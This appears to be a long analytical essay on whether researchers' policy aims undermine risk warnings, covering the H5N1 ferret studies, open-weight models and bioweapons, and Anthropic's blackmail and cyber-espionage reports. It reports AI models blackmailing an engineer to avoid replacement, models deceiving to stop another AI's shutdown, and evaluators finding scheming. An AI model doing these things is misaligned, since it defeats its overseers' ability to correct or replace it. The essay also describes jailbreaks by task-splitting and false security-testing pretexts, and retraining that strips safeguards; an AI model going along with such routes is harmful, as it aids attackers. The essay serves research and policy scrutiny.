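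Many scientists who opposed the restrictions also doubted the danger. The flu virologist Peter Palese argued against censoring the papers and said the official death rate for H5N1 was greatly overstated. Racaniello questioned whether a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people at all. Most of those who stressed the danger, such as Keim, wanted limits on publication or on the experiments. If opposition to the rules had made the warning persuasive, the two camps would probably have agreed more about the danger. One exception was Robert Webster, among the best-known flu researchers, who publicly supported the board's position in January 2012, according to a timeline titled *H5N1*. He was backing limits on work in his own field, which makes him a better example of a costly signal than Fouchier.

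The quality of the evidence probably mattered more than the researchers' motives. Two laboratories had independently made H5N1 spread between ferrets, and the board could read both papers in full. The virus was already known to kill people, while Séralini said that no earlier test had suggested GM food might cause cancer. A reasonable reader would have thought the flu danger more likely to begin with, and then seen better evidence for it. The two cases differ in too many ways to show how much the researchers' policy aims mattered. A better comparison would need a strong study by people who wanted a law, or a weak one by people who opposed it.

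### The camps of 2014

The argument about motives returned in 2014, after several safety failures at US government laboratories. In July the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists and public health experts whose leaders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, asked for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks objectively. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Racaniello, replied that such work was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. The virologist Ian Lipkin signed both statements.

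Critics of the experiments said that researchers whose grants and careers depended on the work had a conflict of interest in judging its safety. Defenders replied that the critics were spreading needless alarm and that few of them worked with dangerous viruses. These arguments give reasons to suspect biased reporting by the researchers and ignorance among the critics, but they don't show how likely an accident is.

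When the two sides did estimate that likelihood, each side's estimate supported its policy position. In December 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put the chance that such work would start a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied in 2015 that the figure for his own laboratory was less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby had based theirs on past infections in other laboratories, and Fouchier argued that his extra precautions made that record irrelevant.

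A reader can judge this dispute without deciding whose motives were worse. Averages from other laboratories may well overstate the risk in an unusually careful one. But trusting Fouchier's figure requires almost complete confidence that he overlooked nothing. Even a one-in-a-million chance that his calculation missed a serious way for the virus to escape could easily matter more than the risk he calculated.

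### US policy in 2026

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and commissioned an outside risk assessment. The pause lasted until December 2017. Klotz and Koblentz called the rules that replaced it a reasonable set of principles, but thought the review process needed strengthening. The main steps since the ferret experiments were:

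| Date | US action |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Agencies must check the research they fund on 15 dangerous agents for possible misuse |
| February 2013 | Extra review before the health department funds H5N1 experiments like Fouchier's |
| October 2014 | Pause on new funding for some flu, SARS and MERS experiments |
| December 2017 | Pause ends, and the health department reviews proposals case by case |
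| May 2024 | One policy replaces the earlier sets of rules and covers more pathogens |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a suspension of funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research |
| July 2026 | The government prohibits federal funding for such research |

The ferret experiments started this sequence, but later events also shaped it, above all the argument over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines the prohibited work by its likely results. Research falls under the ban if it makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, for example, and could have serious consequences for society. Work that might cross this line can receive federal money only after an independent board has reviewed it. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose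 federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover private funding, though officials are considering further measures.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH's director described the policy as the first explicit federal ban on such research. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology, whose members include scientists the rules affect, objected that the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

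Lipsitch's reaction is more informative, because he had campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus but regretted that the public would learn so little about risky projects. He was less sure about the new policy, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that its effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". If he had wanted restrictions regardless of their merits, he would have had little reason to criticise these.

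The new system was still being set up in early December 2026. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance on oversight, and universities and other institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension was to remain in force until agencies had issued their guidance and the new reviews were in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists whose projects NIH had already paused to keep them paused until the agency set out its requirements.

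## Open AI models and pandemic risk: an early study and its critics

In October 2023, researchers at MIT and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio reported that an AI model without safeguards had helped volunteers plan how to obtain the 1918 flu virus. In the same paper, they proposed a law making developers liable for catastrophes that such models help cause. Critics soon pointed out that the experiment had not tested whether the model was more useful than an internet search. Later studies that made this comparison found no statistically significant benefit on their main measures. Yet by 2026 Anthropic was classifying its newest models as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

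### Why people fought over open weights

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or programming interface, where they can watch for misuse and fix problems. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, study, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

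Users can retrain an open model to stop refusing harmful requests. They published an "uncensored" version of one Llama 2 model within two days of Meta releasing the models in 2023. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) estimated that renting the computers to train the largest Llama 2 model would cost $3 million to $6 million. Removing its safeguards cost about $200.

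Lawmakers were deciding at the time how to treat such models. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and some countries wanted to exempt fully open-source models from liability. In the United States, President Biden requested a report on the risks and benefits of open models in his executive order of October 30, 2023. Some supporters of open models saw the request as a step towards a ban.

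### Seventeen volunteers and two versions of Llama

Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The volunteers had one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain the 1918 virus, and they were supposed to tell the models that they meant to cause harm. They questioned Meta's standard version of the largest Llama 2 model and a version nicknamed "Spicy", which outside developers had retrained to answer anything and the team had trained further on virology papers. The team chose the 1918 virus partly because people today have some immunity to it, and estimated a chance of about 95% that it would fail to spread.

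The standard model almost always refused to help, while the Spicy model almost always tried. No volunteer obtained everything on the team's checklist of necessary information, though one came very close. The researchers could get all of it when they questioned the Spicy model themselves. They wrote that the model could guide a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". A reader discussing the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized that condition, since a user who can spot the errors may already know the answers.

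The team concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were. It proposed making developers who release their weights, or let someone steal them, liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set level of deaths or damage. Developers would also have to carry insurance or face severe criminal penalties.

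The experiment is good evidence that cheap retraining can remove a model's safeguards. But the team had no comparison group with internet access alone, so it could not tell whether the model made the task easier. The team had compiled its checklist from online resources and scientific publications, so an expert could evidently find the information without a chatbot, but the study could not show how much of it a beginner would have found.

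### "Propaganda or Science"

The best-known critique is *Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023). 1a3orn argued that anyone who wants to restrict open models because of biological weapons must show both that the models provide information people could not easily get elsewhere and that a lack of information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If the main obstacle is equipment or laboratory skill, a better source of information makes the task only a little easier.

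1a3orn then followed every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several led back to an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers as the Llama study, in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. Like the Llama study, that experiment had no internet-only group. Whether or not the risk is real, the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, had amplified the experiment's findings by citing it in support of an unqualified statement that AI will increase the number of people who could commit bioterrorism.

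Other citations led to statements by Anthropic, which said in 2023 that its models probably had a small effect on biological misuse but could pose a real risk within two to three years. 1a3orn counted this as some evidence but complained that nobody outside the company could see the data behind it.

The foundation Open Philanthropy had funded many of the groups in this chain, including the team behind the Llama study. 1a3orn suggested that either the funder had sincerely wanted to know the answer and the researchers had made an unfortunate oversight, or it had got the citations it wanted to support a policy it already favoured. The stronger criticism, which applies in either case, is that 1a3orn could find no experiment in the chain that might have shown open models to be safe.

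The Llama study's alarming result was almost equally likely whether or not open models added to the danger, so by Bayes' rule it should hardly have changed a reader's belief about whether they did. A model trained on internet text will probably repeat dangerous information whether that information is easy or hard to find online. The Spicy model could have turned out to know nothing useful, though, which would have been mildly reassuring about the models of 2023.

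1a3orn also objected to a change in the paper. Critics had complained that the team trained the model on virology papers and then blamed it for knowing virology. The team then stated in a revised version that this training had not appreciably improved the model, but reported no experiment comparing the model with and without it. 1a3orn drew the hopeful conclusion that developers could safely release models that had never learned virology. This doesn't follow, because the original Llama model may already have learned much of the same material, so the extra papers may have added little.

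### What the researchers conceded

One of the Llama study's authors replied under the post and accepted the main criticism. The author wrote that an internet control would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it. Without it, the paper could not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author maintained that the main point, about future models, still stood, because a capable model works like a cheap expert tutor. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that language models would have no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years, and said that those who would not had to explain why weapons research would be different.

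The argument is reasonable, but it does not depend on the experiment. The author partly agreed, and said the team had thought a demonstration would make the point clearer to policymakers. The study was therefore more useful as persuasion than as a test.

Others in the discussion of *Propaganda or Science* pointed out that 1a3orn had blurred the difference between current and future models. The policy paper said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded the point but replied that the paper made factual claims about models that might be far in the future, while recommending steps to take soon. One of the policy paper's co-authors called the criticism of its biological sources valid. Another commenter, who worked at a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, could recall the foundation asking for only one specific project, a set of case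 studies on standards.

The hardest problem is that secrecy, even when justified, can leave outsiders unable to tell a sound warning from a mistaken one. It came up in a comment from a SecureBio employee. Biosecurity researchers often hold evidence that they think is too dangerous to publish, and the Llama team had withheld its detailed chat logs for this reason. The employee acknowledged that someone who has misread secret evidence is still wrong. 1a3orn answered that a group seeking laws based on secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" and should pay people who disagree with it to examine its reasoning.

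### Adding the missing control group

Two studies in January 2024 compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had the internet alone. For the RAND Corporation report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 15 three-person teams that played attackers. Each team wrote a plan over seven weeks, and experts scored how workable it was. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in scores between teams with and without a model.

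This was weak evidence of safety, because only four teams had the internet alone. A study comparing four teams with eleven has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the gap exceeds about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its result by concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack. Mouton and colleagues had tested only planning, using models from the summer of 2023, and had not measured how far those models were from being useful.

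OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger test with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and the biologists had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each comparison was between two groups of about 25 people, so the test could detect only large effects.

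OpenAI interpreted this as at most a mild benefit, while the RAND team concluded that the models were not capable of planning such an attack. Both results were consistent with either no effect or a moderate one. OpenAI also listed the Llama study among earlier work that had shown that models share dangerous information, but not that they are more helpful than the internet.

### From written plans to a laboratory

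Both studies tested information on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information helped people do the work, and so addressed 1a3orn's second condition. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' filters against dangerous questions were off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus.

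Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). However, the people with AI got further through most of the individual steps. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

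The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body for AI developers and might welcome a reassuring result. But the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

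### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic now sorts its models by two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out that it had crossed an earlier threshold for stronger safeguards |
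| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Has CB-1 capabilities; below CB-2, with some uncertainty |

Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September decision, found that the CB-2 judgement depended mostly on tests in which people tried to get useful help from the model. Such tests take a lot of skilled labour, so outsiders can't easily repeat them.

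These classifications seem to conflict with the laboratory trial, especially because some participants used Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model reported that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of help, and Hong and colleagues found no significant help. These findings can both be true because a cautious company adds safeguards unless it can exclude a serious effect, while researchers report a significant effect only if chance is an unlikely explanation. The trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes both a slight hindrance and a doubling.

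The 2026 models are also newer than any in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate for later systems. However, a company's own classification is weaker public evidence than a controlled trial, and no trial of comparable size has yet tested the 2026 models on novices in a laboratory.

### Did the campaign make later warnings harder to believe?

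Nobody appears to have measured whether people who knew about the Llama study or its funding later gave less credit to warnings from Anthropic or anyone else, so there is no good evidence either way. Some readers did discount the study itself. The reader who objected to its "if" also called it "scaremongering" with a "completely unsupported policy recommendation". Under a post titled *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, one commenter thought the accusation against the funder was far more important than the finding about the evidence.

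In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their letter and criticises such demands for evidence, comparing them to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The quoted passage is about missing evidence and does not mention the Llama study or anyone's motives. The RAND and OpenAI results could have produced the same doubts without any policy campaign, so the politicians' scepticism doesn't settle whether campaigning damaged the study's credibility.

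If the public did grow tired of warnings about AI and bioterrorism, press headlines may have contributed more than a paper with 17 volunteers. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, collected headlines from the period, including a warning in Vox that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". Some people who had spread the early claims also corrected them. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, publicised RAND's result partly because its writer had shared the earlier claims in a newsletter.

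### Premature claims and false ones

A claim is premature if people make it before they have adequate evidence, even if it later turns out to be true. The claim that the open models of 2023 made bioterrorism easier than the internet did was unsupported, and the 2024 studies suggest that any effect was small. The claim about future models was premature, and the Llama study was poor evidence for it. Anthropic's classifications make that claim more plausible than it was in 2023 and seem to bear out the company's forecast of two to three years, but Anthropic made both the forecast and the classifications.

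1a3orn criticized the quality of the evidence and did not claim to have shown that open models would stay safe. Using that critique in 2026 to dismiss tests of much stronger models would be a mistake.

The debate over open weights has since shifted to how capable a model must be before releasing it does more harm than good. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people. An extra 0.1% chance a year would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so the estimate requires an added chance of roughly 0.3%, or a deadlier pandemic. Its author calls the estimate quite uncertain, partly because it depends on how many moderately competent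 people would attempt an attack, which model tests can't measure.

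## An AI that blackmailed in a test

The main fault in the Llama study was that it had no comparison group. When Anthropic published its blackmail tests in May and June 2025, critics complained instead that the researchers had kept rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaved. Anthropic had admitted much of this before the critics raised it. The complaint matters more for some claims about the tests than for others.

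### An engineer, an affair and a replacement

The first test appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model. Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

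Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. The widely quoted rate of 84% is for the version of the emails in which the new system was more capable than Claude and shared its values. When the emails implied that the new system had different values, Claude blackmailed the engineer even more often.

Anthropic wrote that it had designed the scenario so that "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". When Claude had other ways to argue for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, it strongly preferred them. In the system card, Anthropic described extreme actions like blackmail as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. It said they did not seem to reflect a tendency present in ordinary use, and concluded that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

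Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, tested an early version of the model with its own scenarios. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version, and Anthropic published the advice. Anthropic blamed most of the problem on a fault that made the early version too willing to obey harmful instructions, which it said it had since largely fixed. It also pointed out that Apollo had told the model in most of its prompts to pursue some goal "at any cost". Apollo's tests were not repeated on the final model, so they can't confirm the 84% figure.

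### Sixteen models from several companies

In June, Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models, including some from competitors. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in up to 96% of runs. According to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, a news report, the rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek's R1. Some other models blackmailed much less often. Rates fell, but not to zero, when the replacement had the same goals as the current model. Some models misbehaved more often when the harmful act was corporate espionage instead of blackmail. Anthropic left two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, out of the main results because they often misunderstood the scenario.

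The researchers again stressed how artificial the set-up was. Fortune (2025) quoted them as saying they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They also warned that a model that reads about an affair in a short set of emails may assume it is supposed to use that information. They called this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later.

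Anthropic also compared runs by what Claude wrote about its situation, a comparison that the software developer Simon Willison highlighted. Claude blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect the opposite, or no difference. However, the researchers could not assign Claude's statements at random, so runs in which it called the situation real may have differed in other ways. A model's written reasoning may also not accurately reflect what caused its behaviour.

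If models behave better when they recognise a test, a contrived scenario could make a model look safer than it is, even though the researchers built the scenario to provoke bad behaviour.

### What Anthropic wanted from lawmakers

On October 14, 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation, in reply to a post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Pietsch reported that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. The argument has continued. Kahn reported that in August 2026 Amodei wrote a long defence of the company's approach to regulation on X after Gavin Baker, an investor, criticised it on the *All-In* podcast.

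Anthropic had a stake in regulation. Around the time it published the blackmail tests, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing almost all state and local AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban, and the news site Semafor reported that the company was lobbying against it. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation.

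Other facts fit the accusation less well. Mowshowitz wrote in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode of the All-In Podcast* (2025) that Anthropic had asked for major changes to soften SB 1047, the earlier California bill, got them, and still did not endorse it. A company that wanted heavy rules to crush its smaller rivals would have had little reason to do that, although one that wanted to shape the rules for its own convenience might. Mowshowitz also argued that making an enemy of the White House was bad for business. Semafor's Reed Albergotti thought it might benefit the company in the long run by helping it recruit researchers who admired its principles.

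Better evidence of a policy aim comes from inside Anthropic. A member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one unnamed employee's account, and wanting politicians to understand a risk is different from wanting a law that hurts competitors. But the account confirms that at least some of the team had an audience in mind, and it gives readers good reason to suspect that the researchers chose a scenario about an affair partly because it was dramatic and easy to remember.

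### Where the figure of 200 comes from

In April 2026 Sacks called the blackmail study irresponsible and said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get the result they wanted. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* quoted the number but gave no source for it.

The closest earlier match seems to be *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The post, published the day the June study came out, says the scenarios had taken "hundreds of iterations to develop", also without a source. The system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions "dozens of task variants", but that phrase covers all of Anthropic's tests for self-preservation, and one variant might go through many revisions. The exact figure of 200 is therefore unconfirmed, but Sacks's broader point, that the researchers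 searched hard for this behaviour, is almost certainly right. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how many versions it discarded and how the models behaved in each.

If the figure is correct, a single shocking transcript from such a long search would be almost no evidence of anything more than a fluke. If a model blackmailed at random in 1% of runs, whatever the prompt, 200 runs would produce at least one case about 87% of the time. But a fluke would not keep recurring when researchers reran the same prompt. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing ten or more cases in 100 fresh runs is less than one in ten million. Testing 200 prompts this way and reporting the highest count would raise that chance to only about one in 65,000. Anthropic reported rates of 84% and 96%, and similar scenarios led other companies' models to blackmail too. Luck can't explain those results, so the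 search does not undermine the claim that these models will blackmail someone under some conditions.

The search makes the percentages nearly useless as estimates of how often the model blackmails. If the final prompt produced blackmail in 96% of runs and the 199 before it produced none, the average across all the prompts would be about 0.5%. The rate in ordinary use would probably be even lower, because the researchers were choosing prompts they thought might work.

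Revising a prompt until a model misbehaves also weakens claims about *why* it misbehaved. After enough revisions, researchers could unintentionally end up with a prompt that strongly hints at the ending they expect. The model would still have written the threat, but it would be harder to conclude that it was trying to save itself.

The LessWrong post usefully suggests measuring how long it takes people to elicit the behaviour. The results would then include the search effort, and critics would not have to guess it. However, the post wrongly states that every model had a rate above 80%, when DeepSeek's was 79% and several others were much lower.

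### "The only logical result"

Sacks next objected that the scenario had made blackmail "really the only logical result", and that the model was following a form of instruction, not scheming. He was right that Anthropic had removed the milder ways for Claude to protect itself. But Claude could still do nothing and accept being replaced, and in the May test it refrained from blackmail in 16% of runs. Blackmail is the only logical choice for a system that cares more about its own survival than about the person it threatens, and the researchers wanted to find out whether Claude would act like such a system.

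Later results also count against this objection. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, never attempted blackmail in the company's version of the test, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If the scenario had left no reasonable alternative to blackmail, the newer model should have chosen it too.

Haiku may have behaved well partly because it recognised a famous test. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. An early version of that model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's previous experiments, probably because its training data included published transcripts of that experiment.

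### No cases "in the wild"

Sacks's third objection was that, a year later, nobody had seen this behaviour in real use. Anthropic had never said it was common there, and if the behaviour does not appear in ordinary contexts, as the company believes, one would expect few cases or none.

How much the absence of blackmail proves depends on how often the conditions for it arose, not on how often people used Claude. Those conditions are that a model controls an email account on its own, learns that it will be replaced, has compromising information about the person responsible, and has no better way to object. Few companies are likely to have created that situation by accident. If it had arisen ten times without any blackmail, the true rate in such situations could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it had arisen a thousand times without any, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

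Outsiders might not hear of a real case, either. A person who received such a threat would have a motive to keep quiet, because reporting it could expose the secret. The company's logs might still contain a record of the threat, but outsiders would learn of it only if someone checked the logs and was willing to publish the result.

### What apes learned, or did not

The most thorough criticism came from people who take the danger seriously, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that humans do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. It argued that the field needed better methods because its claims mattered so much.

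The ape researchers had exciting anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many people took this as a new phrase. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. In his longest "sentence", Nim begged for an orange with 16 signs and no grammar. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

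Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in studies of scheming. Many relied on anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described their results in exaggerated terms. As far as they could tell, none of the main papers they discussed had yet gone through formal peer review. They also thought the researchers were at risk of groupthink, which would be knowledge bias rather than dishonesty, because many belonged to a small community that already expected powerful AI soon and worried about it.

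They used the blackmail test as an example of a scenario that researchers had crafted to encourage bad behaviour. According to the study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They thought the test showed that models *can* produce harmful behaviour, but revealed little about how inclined models are to do so or how common it would be in the real world. They also objected to the claim that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions", arguing that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown any wish to commit crimes off stage.

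Anthropic does not seem to have published a direct reply. The criticism fits some parts of its study better than others. The complaint about anecdotes is weak, because the researchers counted behaviour over many runs and, as The Next Web noted, released their code. Other people can therefore repeat the final experiment, unlike an afternoon with Washoe, but not the search that led to it. The prompts discarded during that search are the nearest equivalent to the training sessions that ape researchers failed to record.

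The study also made some comparisons, such as between replacements with the same or different goals. It lacked the control Summerfield and colleagues wanted, which was a harmless story with the same structure. They suggested telling a model to recommend one dessert but also telling it that another was better. If models wavered between the desserts as often as they wavered over obeying a shutdown order, the alarming results might show only that contradictory instructions confuse them. That experiment would be valuable, but developers train models to treat blackmail very differently from a choice of dessert, so treating them alike would itself be a failure of training.

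The comparison with an actor helps explain the behaviour but is less reassuring about its consequences. An actor's threats stay on the stage, whereas an AI with a working email account would send them to a real person, whether it was "scheming" or playing a part. The comparison does show that the model's behaviour in one elaborate story is not a safe guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Summerfield and colleagues have the stronger argument on that point, and the blackmail tests do not provide enough evidence to call the behaviour "scheming".

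### Later experiments

For a working paper of March 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a simple task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. According to Fortune (2026), all seven acted deceptively to prevent it, and the researchers wrote that every model "went to extraordinary lengths" to preserve the other AI. This suggests that misbehaviour around shutdowns is not peculiar to Anthropic's scenario, but it does not replicate the blackmail result, because the task and the harmful behaviour were different. The researchers' phrase is also the sort of language that Summerfield and colleagues had warned against, since it implies determination and the experiment measured only behaviour.

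Anthropic then studied how to prevent the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

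These results make it harder to dismiss the original tests as pure publicity. The tests revealed a fault that engineers could study and reduce, which would have been worthwhile even if no politician had heard of them. But training on similar cases had poor results, which is a reason for caution about the newer models' perfect scores. A score of zero on a well-known test is good evidence that the model no longer blackmails in that test, but weaker evidence about situations nobody has tried.

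Anthropic also said that stories about evil AI on the internet had contributed to the behaviour. Elon Musk asked on X whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, was to blame, and added, "Maybe me too". If Anthropic's explanation is right, it partly supports the critics who thought Claude was acting out a familiar plot, but it also means such plots can influence what a model does when it has tools.

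### From the study to the headlines

Anthropic's caveats were clear, but headlines rarely included them. Harvey (2025), in *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, wrote that every major model tested had done "the same thing", which hid large differences between the models. The headline also turned a result about 16 models in an artificial scenario into a prediction about all AI models. The title of the report that gave the figures for GPT-4.1 and R1 limited the claim to "most AI models", but still used "will" for their resorting to blackmail.

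Public figures both exaggerated and understated the result. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", according to Fox Business. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers had given the models access to the emails. Sacks understated the result by reducing it to a model following instructions. The reported instructions told Claude to think about its goals but did not tell it to threaten anyone.

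Some commentators who favour safety work tried to keep the finding in proportion. In *Claude 4 You*, Mowshowitz called the blackmail a warning sign but thought it was practically impossible to trigger without trying. He also quoted David Manheim's comparison with the only car company that publishes how many people its cars kill. That company would look uniquely dangerous, although it would have the clearest incentive to reduce the number.

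A Fortune (2025) commentary likewise argued that hiding such tests would breed mistrust, but that headlines about an evil, plotting AI were of little use to anyone. It quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the people who needed this information were those who, like him, followed the field closely. Such readers would probably look for the test conditions behind the 84%. The policymakers whom Anthropic's team member hoped to reach were more likely to hear the story second-hand, without those conditions.

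Even a headline has room for the most important condition. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) included it in two words.

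## Two cyber-attack warnings from one company

The blackmail tests took place in an invented company, but Anthropic has also issued two warnings about real computer systems. In November 2025 it reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about thirty organisations. In April 2026 it kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Critics suspected the company of similar motives both times, but outsiders had far more to check the second time.

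### Thirty targets, and a share of 80 to 90%

Anthropic noticed the attackers in mid-September 2025, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. To get past Claude's safeguards, they split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

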